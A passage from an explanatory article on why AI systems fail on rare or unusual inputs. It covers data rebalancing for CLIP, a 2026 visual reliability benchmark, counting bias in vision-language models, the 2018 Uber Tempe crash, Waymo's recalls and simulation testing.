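With the same amount of training, accuracy on "Let It Wag!" rose from 35.5% to 46.5% for one web collection and from 31.9% to 42.1% for another. ImageNet accuracy also rose by about 5 points for both. In shorter runs, making all the groups equal gave 19.5%, slightly below the 20.2% for α = 0.2, but both were well above the 13.4% for natural proportions.

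Accuracy fell for some common objects after rebalancing. For the first collection, accuracy on bird species rose from 51% to 65%, while accuracy on car models fell from 84% to 75%. The web has plenty of car pictures, so rebalancing may have removed some that the model needed to tell similar cars apart.

In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2025) balanced each training batch across 12,253 named concepts. In a small training run, this raised accuracy on "Let It Wag!" from 5.1% to 7.5%, while limiting the number of pictures per concept in advance gave only 5.3%. Repeating pictures gives a concept more weight but adds no new examples of it, and the advantage over ordinary sampling shrank in longer training, when the model could see the same picture up to 50 times.

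Developers of larger systems have also adopted the idea. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes using concept balancing to choose 85 million training images for an open model that answers questions about pictures.

### Generating the missing pictures

Image generators could in principle supply any number of pictures of letter openers, but the results so far are mixed. A CLIP model trained on 30 million synthetic image-text pairs scored 9% on "Let It Wag!", while a model of the same design trained on 12 million real pairs scored 11%.

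One reason may be that image generators learn from the same web pictures, where the same objects are rare. A generator that can't draw an ocarina can't produce pictures that teach a classifier what one looks like. Udandarao and colleagues had three generators draw 25 common and 25 rare concepts, then searched a set of real photographs for the closest match to each drawing. The match showed the right concept 8 to 13 points less often for the rare concepts.

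Somebody also has to decide what to generate. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023) describes a model trained on synthetic pictures whose subjects came from the category lists of existing data sets, about 47% of them from ImageNet's 1,000 names. This method can fill gaps that people know about, but it will not add a kind of chair that nobody has listed.

Synthetic captions may be more useful for now. When Ghosh and colleagues had a model rewrite the captions to mention the objects in each picture, accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points on ImageNet but by only about one point on "Let It Wag!".

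### Whether more data will be enough

Udandarao and colleagues think that scale alone won't solve the problem. Increasing the training set from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION's web collections raised one large CLIP model's score on "Let It Wag!" from 46.6% to 51.0%, or about 6 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 90% would take nearly 3 quadrillion pairs, while the largest training set in the Google experiment with Dollar Street had 100 billion. A person who has seen one ocarina can usually recognise the next, and a method that also learned from fewer examples would not need most of this data.

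The case for steady progress is that developers don't have to rely on collecting more data. Rebalancing added 10 to 11 points, which was more than the gain from increasing the data fivefold. Larger networks and better filtering had already taken the best model to 72%. Steady progress seems the better forecast for concepts that people can name and find pictures of, and the extrapolation to quadrillions mainly shows that collecting more of the same data is a poor strategy.

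Rebalancing is a less convincing solution for rare kinds within a category. It can only repeat what the collection contains, and a list of concepts that includes "chair" doesn't show whether kneeling chairs are missing. Learning from very few examples would help more, because developers often discover such a gap only when a user runs into it. Udandarao and colleagues suggest letting models look up descriptions or examples of rare things, which would avoid retraining the model for each one.

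Later studies found related patterns in CLIP-type models. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy on generated pictures of two concepts correlated at 0.99 with how often, relative to chance, the two appeared together in its training captions, with an accuracy gap of 18%. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that the objects' separate frequencies were enough to predict how well CLIP handled combinations. Both findings can be true, but they suggest different remedies, since more pictures of each object are much easier to find than pictures of every pair.

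It is less clear whether the curve holds for the leading multimodal models of 2026. Wen and colleagues suspected that models that generate text depend more on frequency than CLIP does. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that language models recall facts better when the topic is more common in their data and when the model is larger, but it tested text, not pictures. The curve must also flatten as accuracy approaches 100%, so in the strongest models any remaining effect may be limited to the rarest concepts. Checking this would require counts of how often each concept appears in their training data.

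## Humanity's First Exam: errors of 2026 models on easy pictures

Web pictures show coffee mugs far more often than letter openers, so rarity can't explain why a 2026 model would have trouble with mugs. One question in Humanity's First Exam asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies have got it wrong. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The answers are green, yellow, white, blue and blue.

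*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of the same name, which Google released in November 2026. The test has 544 questions, 316 of them with a picture, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

### Choosing questions that models get wrong

Kelly and colleagues began with mistakes that people had posted on social media after new models came out. They sorted these by the ability involved, such as counting objects, and wrote new questions for each ability. In May and June 2026 they tried each question four times on five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. It also had to be simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd.

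The final set consists of 136 families of four questions. Each family has an original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Google keeps 432 of the questions private, which protects them from copying better than ObjectNet's red border does.

The questions are easy for people, but people still get some wrong. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters' average was 90.8%. If that average covers the same questions, about 37% of them had one wrong answer. The best models scored higher than 90.8% on a single try.

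### Sixteen right answers in a row

The stricter score counts a family as solved only if the model answers all four questions correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but solved only 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.7%, and the weakest model solved 18.6%.

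A high average can hide unreliable answers because small error rates add up. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five variants in a row right with probability

0.97⁵ = 0.859,

or about 86%. For 16 answers the figure is 0.97¹⁶ = 0.614. A shopkeeper who used this model to count the stock on 16 shelves would get a completely correct list only about three times in five.

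The 86% for five answers happens to match the leading models' average, but the models had to get 16 answers right, so they did much better than they would have if their errors were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. With independent errors, it would have solved 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the families, but it solved 92.4%. Its errors must have been concentrated in a few families. If they all fell in the 7.6% of families it didn't solve, it was wrong on about 2.2/7.6 = 29% of its tries there.

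Such clusters are likely because each new try starts from the same picture, and the variants in a family need the same skill. A model that loses track of overlapping mugs will probably also lose track of overlapping bowls.

The clustering can be extreme on longer tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 simulated business tasks, each attempted 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of single attempts and completed 46.9% of the tasks all 20 times. If its errors were independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be about 1 in 50,000. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time.

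*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) sorts questions by how a model handles several rewordings of each. An ability is "reliable" if the model gets every version right, "brittle" if it gets only some right and "absent" if it gets none. The leading models' failures on Google's test were brittle, since all five could solve every family when they needed only one success in four tries. A user can often catch a brittle error by asking again and comparing the answers, unless the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

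### Why longer reasoning helped less with pictures

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, the two largest types were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Picture questions are 58% of the test, so they produced at least 1.9 times as many errors per question as text questions.

Letting models reason for longer before answering helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols, probably because a text question contains everything the model needs. When adding up a bill, the model can write out each step and check it against the original numbers. For a picture, a network first turns the pixels into lists of numbers, and the written reasoning depends on what the model extracts from them. If the model has mistaken the steam above one mug for background, writing more about the mugs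 will probably repeat the mistake. A person would look again more closely. Some models can do something similar by running code that enlarges part of a picture, but this test didn't allow code.

A harder test from October 2026, Humanity's Sixth Sense, supports the same conclusion. It has 522 questions about pictures and video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. According to a Russian news report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), people scored 93.1% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The test's makers attributed 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to vision and 5% to logic. Longer reasoning didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Cropping the pictures made little difference, so a closer look may not be enough when the model can't identify which detail matters.

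### Dogs with five legs

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to pictures that contradict something they have learned. They used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 kinds of animal, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and checked the results by hand. They also altered logos, flags and game boards, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The test had 1,392 images, counting three sizes of each picture and a set of optical illusions.

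Five leading models from early 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. The table shows their average results on the altered ones.

| Picture | Correct count | Usual or expected count |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Altered car and shoe logos | 6% | 93% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9% | 89% |
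| Chess and Chinese chess sets with a piece removed or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2% | 93% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22% | 43% |

The published average of 17% includes yes-or-no questions about the illusions, on which the models did no better than guessing. The average for the six counting tasks alone is 11%.

People could see the alterations. Volunteers who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time, and even those who saw it for a fifth of a second were right 50% of the time.

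Repeating the questions helped little. When Vo and colleagues ran two of the models five times, the most frequent answer to a question came up 93% of the time on average, but accuracy was only 18%. A consistency test therefore also has to check whether the answers are correct.

The newest models in the study were Grok-4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, so the study doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do. GPT-5 answered correctly for 85% of the chess sets but only 5% of the animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found a similar weakness with different pictures. GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of the originals and 15.1% of the altered versions, and 84.5% of its answers for the altered pictures gave the usual number. The effect depended heavily on the subject, and GPT-5 scored higher on altered industrial pictures (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

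### Training data and the rival explanations

Almost no collection of photographs includes five-legged dogs, and even a perfectly representative sample of dogs would leave them out. Because real dogs almost always have four legs, a model can do well in training by answering "four" without counting. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures are therefore weak evidence that the models counted. This shortcut is like identifying a toaster by the worktop it sits on. It would be harmless for pet photographs but not for product inspection, where the purpose is to find the item with a missing screw.

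If training data caused the errors, the wrong answers should match the typical version of the object, and they did. For the animals, though, poor perception would produce the same pattern, because a model that overlooks one leg of a five-legged dog also answers four. Pictures with something removed are a better test, because overlooking a piece can't explain why a model counts 32 pieces on a chessboard with 31. The chess pictures all had a piece removed or replaced, and 68% of the answers still gave the usual number.

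Image resolution explains few of the errors. Enlarging the pictures from 384 to 1,152 pixels on the longer side raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%. The size of the altered detail may matter more, since the models were right on 18% of the shoe logos but only 0.4% of the car badges, which were much smaller. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38%, but some pictures were also cropped in the process, so the gain could come from removing misleading context or from making details easier to see. Borji's cropped ObjectNet pictures had the same problem.

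LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, overlooks the fifth leg on nearly every five-legged animal, even though its visual encoder, the network that turns pixels into numbers, usually registers it. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals, and it was right 95% of the time. The complete model scored 50% on the same choice because it nearly always answered "four". A similar classifier trained on the last layer of the language model was right 89% of the time, so the information had mostly survived to that layer but the model wasn't using it.

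An image generator had added the fifth legs in this experiment, so the classifier may have detected traces of editing instead of counting legs, much as networks identified data sets by traces of resizing. The complete model also got only 66% on plain drawings of four or five rectangles, where no animal could mislead it, so some of its trouble was evidently with counting itself. Larger models may behave differently.

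Question wording had little effect on the five leading models. "Count the legs" gave almost the same accuracy as "How many legs does this animal have?", and an instruction to rely only on what was visible added 2 points. But *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that questions directing two open models to particular parts of a picture could remove the bias. Labeled examples also helped some models. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 10% to 25% when the prompt included one normal and one five-legged animal with labels, and to 61% when Vo and colleagues also described the labels as verified and stated that the next animal was unusual. With the same help, o4-mini reached only 8%, and its written reasoning sometimes contradicted the labels.

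The most direct evidence comes from changing the training data. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports the results of further training two small Qwen models on computer-drawn birds and normally four-legged animals, with varying numbers of legs. Their scores on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and the training method. The gains on other altered objects were smaller and less consistent. The test pictures and questions hadn't changed, so neither resolution nor wording can explain the improvement. Larger gains on animals would be expected if the training filled a coverage gap.

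Most answers were still wrong, however. Training models to point to each object they count worked better. Moondream-2B, a small model trained this way, answered correctly for 74% of the altered animals, and Molmo-72B reached 90% on those for which it used pointing. Their training data probably contained few or no five-legged animals. The errors on the grids are also hard to explain by memory, because Vo and colleagues invented the grids. More than half of those errors matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

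Training data therefore seem to explain why a model expects four legs, but a model that has learned to locate each leg can overcome that expectation without having seen an animal with more or fewer. The same may be true of the steaming mugs. Web captions often mention coffee mugs but seldom say how many lack steam, so models may lack practice with such questions rather than examples of mugs. Google's published scores don't test this explanation.

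### What selected questions say about everyday use

A 3% error rate on Humanity's First Exam doesn't mean that a model gets 3% of easy questions wrong in everyday use. Suppose that 2% of the easy questions people ask are of the kind in the test, and that a model gets 3% of those and 0.1% of the rest wrong. Its everyday error rate is then

(0.02 × 3%) + (0.98 × 0.1%) = 0.16%.

The true shares are unknown, so the everyday rate can't be calculated from the test.

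Choosing questions by past failures can also affect comparisons between models. Two of the five models on the panel came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, the test may be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which took first place. Luck also affects which questions qualify. At least one error in 20 tries is enough, so a question that each model gets wrong only 1% of the time has an 18% chance of qualifying.

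Selecting questions that models get wrong makes the test practical. At an everyday error rate of 0.16%, a random sample of 544 easy questions would produce about one wrong answer, too few to show what kinds of mistakes a model makes. Google is running a contest until 15 December 2026 to collect more everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

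## Driverless cars: the 2018 Tempe crash and Waymo's recalls

Driverless cars, like the models in Google's test, rarely fail, but some failures are serious enough that government agencies publish accounts of them. The accounts of a fatal crash in 2018 and several later faults describe how the car interpreted what was in front of it and what it did next.

A driverless car's software works in stages. Perception finds objects in the data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labels each one, for example as a "pedestrian". Prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. A detailed map, made in advance, shows lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. A wrong label can cause a crash by making the prediction wrong, but a car can also hit something it has labelled correctly.

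### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

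| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
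| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar first detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

### How each new label erased her path

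The software had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and "other" for unknown objects. A person walking a bicycle falls between pedestrian and bicyclist. The wrong label might still have done no harm if the software had detected that the object was moving steadily across the road.

To predict an object's movement, the software combined a typical goal for its label with its tracking history, meaning its past positions. When the label changed, the software ignored the history and started again. A single position shows neither speed nor direction, so the prediction then depended on the goal alone. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to follow the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

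The lane widths suggest that she walked roughly 30 feet in the 5.6 seconds, or about 5 feet per second. Two positions a second apart would have shown her getting closer to the car's lane. Instead, the software treated her as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the road. Its label for unknown objects didn't help, because the software assumed they would behave in the safest possible way.

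The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it classified them as a pedestrian throughout. In one passage, the NTSB says the software failed to label the victim a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for jaywalking, which better fits the agency's description of the design.

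Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company used motorised dummies to train operators for this. Its test cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles in total. More miles of the same kind would not have given the software a goal that its designers had left out. None of the NTSB's findings mentions training data, so the crash is not evidence that the classifier had seen too few people pushing bicycles.

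### A second without braking

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over, but the software gave no warning when the delay began.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Braking at its limit of 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) was no longer enough, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gently.

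According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began, and it covered 19 of them during the delay. Police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 miles per hour in about 21 metres. That figure doesn't allow for the time brakes take to reach full force, so without the delay the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. If the software had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, the car would have had 48 metres and could have stopped in about 42 without exceeding its own limits.

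Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have saved the woman. It was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her walk. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

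### The operator and the company

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. A television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and did not look up until about a second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down.

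The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017, and it seldom checked the videos of its operators. It had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. It did too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

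The label changes were therefore one cause among several. A continuous track, immediate braking, Volvo's system or an attentive operator could each have prevented the death or made it less likely.

Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber changed its software so that it kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer delayed braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Because that version differed in several ways, the simulation doesn't show which change mattered most.

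### Six faults that Waymo reported

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody behind the wheel. Like any carmaker in the United States, it must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and correct them, a process called a recall. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means updating their software.

| Report filed | What happened | Stage at fault, from Waymo's description |
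|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup truck | Prediction |
| June 2024 | A car hit a utility pole | Map and perception |
| May 2025 | Cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Perception or planning |
| December 2025 | Cars stopped for school buses, then moved off too early | Prediction, which led to a wrong plan |
| May 2026 | A car drove on into a flooded stretch of road | Planning |
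| July 2026 | Cars entered construction zones on freeways | Perception, planning or both |

Waymo wrote these six reports itself, and in each it left the cause field empty or marked it "not reported". The last column is therefore based on short descriptions of each defect. None of the six reports mentions training data.

The clearest edge case is a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards in Phoenix in December 2023, at an angle that left it sticking out into the next lane. One Waymo car hit the pickup from behind, and a second hit it several minutes later. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly. Unlike most towed vehicles, the pickup didn't follow directly behind the vehicle towing it.

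The pole, in a Phoenix alley, was a matter of several conditions coming together. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four that all had to be true:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface for driving.
- Perception had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
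- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but presumably it estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, the car had detected the pole and mistaken it for something fairly harmless. The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. Checking each condition separately won't reveal a fault that appears only when all four coincide, just as it wouldn't for the sorter that fails only on upside-down yellow bricks at one angle. If each condition held in 1% of situations, independently of the others, all four would coincide once in 100 million.

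Chains and gates were a more persistent problem, with 16 known collisions between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded, but does not give a count for each.

The school-bus fault arose from a software update in August 2025 that changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars were also programmed not to block buses and other priority vehicles, and this rule had caused no such trouble before the update. Afterwards, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a bus but then drove on because their software determined that they were blocking it. The police issued 12 citations, and no collisions resulted.

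In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo first kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, and was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. Restricting where a car drives is another way to deal with a case it can't handle, as long as somebody can predict where that case will occur.

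In these last two recalls, the cars had evidently recognised the bus and the water. More pictures of buses or floods would not obviously have helped, because the mistake was in how the software responded after recognising them correctly.

### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in late 2025. On two days in April 2026, its cars drove six times past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo stopped freeway rides, updated the software to recognise such zones better and slow down in them, and began resuming the rides on 25 June.

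The problem recurred on 5 November, when three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in a manoeuvre called a traffic break. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

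On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways. Waymo also suspended its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its rides on city streets were unaffected. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said that the May corrections had not prevented the new incidents. The department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before it lifts the ban.

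Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one of which concerns closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision. According to the car news site Carscoops, only the closed-lane recall still had no fix at the end of November. For now, Waymo is dealing with the problem by keeping passengers off freeways.

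The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. This looks a little like Tempe, where the software lost the information it had gathered about the woman each time her label changed, but the published accounts don't say whether the Waymo software had lost its record of the signal or treated the signal as no longer applying. Waymo finished installing the fix for this recall on 6 November.

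NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's school-bus fix worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Closed lanes are hard to define for much the same reason as chairs. Workers can close a lane with cones, barrels, signs or a parked truck, and the police can do it with one patrol car that weaves from side to side. These methods look different but serve the same purpose. A car that detects every cone correctly must still work out that together they mean the lane is closed. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), similarly says that these cars can identify everything on the road but often can't understand the context.

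### Fewer injuries and stranger mistakes

Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June. Potter also gives Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

These results are compatible with the recalls, partly because most of the recalled faults injured nobody. The collisions with the pickup, the pole, the chains and the gates caused no injuries, and the incidents with school buses and closed freeway lanes involved no collisions. An injury rate counts only harm that has happened, so it leaves out all of these incidents. Passing a stopped school bus is still dangerous, because a child might step out.

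Even if strange mistakes do injure people, they may hardly affect the average injury crash rate. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, or 270 in 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave about 49. If five of those came from mistakes that no human driver would make, removing all five would raise the reduction only to 84%. People mostly crash for ordinary reasons, such as drinking, tiredness, speeding or using a phone. A car that avoids those crashes can be much safer overall and still handle a line of cones worse than a learner driver would.

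An average over all roads can also hide poor performance on one type of road. Suppose a tenth of Waymo's miles were on freeways, where it was no safer than human drivers, and that human drivers crash equally often on freeways and streets. A 91% reduction in crashes on streets would still produce an overall reduction of 82%. The actual freeway share is probably small, because the freeway service opened to the public less than a year before the analysis ended. The 82% is good evidence about Waymo's driving as a whole, but much weaker evidence about its freeway driving.

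Unlike human drivers, all the cars in a fleet can also make the same mistake. If one person misreads a lane closure, the next driver will probably read it correctly. Seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes near San Francisco on the same day, and two hit the same pickup. This resembles the clustered errors in Humanity's First Exam, where a model that failed one question was likely to fail its variants too. But because the cars share software, one successful update corrects every car.

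### What twenty million miles can miss

Suppose that a certain scene occurs once in ten million miles on average. By the formula for rare events, the chance that it is absent from twenty million miles of driving is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^20,000,000 ≈ e⁻² = 13.5%,

or about 14%. As with rare chair designs, the gaps add up. If there are 1,000 different scenes that are each this rare, about 135 of them will be missing. Together, those 135 occur about once every 74,000 miles, so a fleet that drives a million miles a week would meet one of them about 14 times a week.

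More driving helps a great deal with scenes of this frequency. In 270 million miles, each would occur 27 times on average, and the chance of missing any one of them would be negligible. But a rarer scene that occurs once in 500 million miles would still have a 58% chance of being absent.

The formula assumes independent samples, but Uber's 560,000 miles in Tempe were repeated drives around one loop. When several cars pass the same roadworks, they record one scene several times. No amount of driving on dry days would include a flooded road.

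Most of Waymo's recalls involved familiar kinds of scenes. In Baron's report *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana calls an incident in which a car drove around a stopped school bus an "edge case". But stopped school buses, gates and roadworks are all common in American cities. If there was an edge case, it was in how the software combined several ordinary facts, which a count of the objects in the training data could not have revealed.

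### Building rare scenes in a simulator

Developers can also create rare scenes in a simulator instead of waiting to encounter them. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker et al., 2026) does this to test how driving models respond to situations missing from the standard version of CARLA, a widely used simulator. It adds new obstacles, wild animals crossing the street, vehicles parked in unexpected positions and misleading visual details.

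According to *BLUE* (2026), a paper about another driving model, the test has 200 short routes averaging 219 metres. They form 100 pairs, each with one route containing a standard CARLA scenario and one containing an unusual version of it. Both routes have the same road, starting points, traffic and goal, so a difference in the results should come from the unusual element. ObjectNet's photographs lacked this kind of control.

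The unusual routes cover 17 kinds of scenario in four groups. One group contains visual changes that shouldn't affect the driving. Another tests whether the model steers around unfamiliar obstacles, and a third tests whether it brakes for unfamiliar things such as a crossing animal. The last group requires unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping when something blocks the whole road.

Each model gets a success rate for the ordinary routes and another for the unusual ones. The relative change is

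100 × (unusual − ordinary) / ordinary.

If a model completed 80 of the ordinary routes and 60 of the unusual ones, the change would be 100 × (60 − 80)/80 = −25%, although the difference is 20 percentage points. The 100 pairs are divided among 17 kinds of scenario, with only about six pairs of each kind, so the overall change is much more reliable than the result for any one kind.

Gerstenecker and colleagues found that none of the models had learned a general representation of obstacles. A model called TF++ hit objects that blocked its path, without responding to the lidar data that should have revealed them. Lidar measures the distance to surfaces, so a car can use it to detect an animal ahead without recognising what it is. Models also lacked a cautious fallback for uncertain situations, such as pedestrians walking on the road. These were research models in a simulator, so their failures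 are weak evidence of how often Waymo's cars would make the same mistakes.

Simulation is most useful once developers know what to test. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering a scene that occurs on average once every ten million miles, and just as far again to check a fix. In a simulator, developers can run the same scene as often as they like and vary one detail at a time without putting anyone in danger. Uber could have simulated pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk before the Tempe crash, since its operators already knew that people did this.

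A simulator can't show how often a scene occurs on real roads, so its results can't replace an injury rate. Its sensor data may also be cleaner than real sensor data, as in Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash. Someone also has to think of a scene before simulating it. Few people would have thought of a pickup travelling backwards and sideways behind a tow truck, though it was easy to describe after the first collision. Poles and alleys are obvious things to simulate, but a simulation would have exposed the fault behind the collision with the pole in the alley only if the car had also tried to pull over beside a pole where the map lacked a hard edge.

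## Open-set recognition: systems that can answer "none of these"

Developers can't anticipate every scene or object, but they can try to build a system that detects when an object is unfamiliar. In open-set recognition, a system must name objects from the categories it has learned and reject everything else as unknown. It could then ask a person for help or, if it is driving a car, slow down.

### Why an unknown object can get a confident label

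A closed-set classifier has to give a horse one of the labels on its list, and it may do so with high confidence. The reason is softmax, the kind of formula that also turns CLIP's similarities into probabilities. If an ordinary classifier's raw scores, called logits, are z₁ to z_K, the probability of category i is

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a classifier has only three categories and receives photographs of a dining chair and a horse. The logits in the table are invented.

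| | Chair | Stool | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for the dining chair | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Logits for the horse | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| Probabilities for either photograph | 99.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

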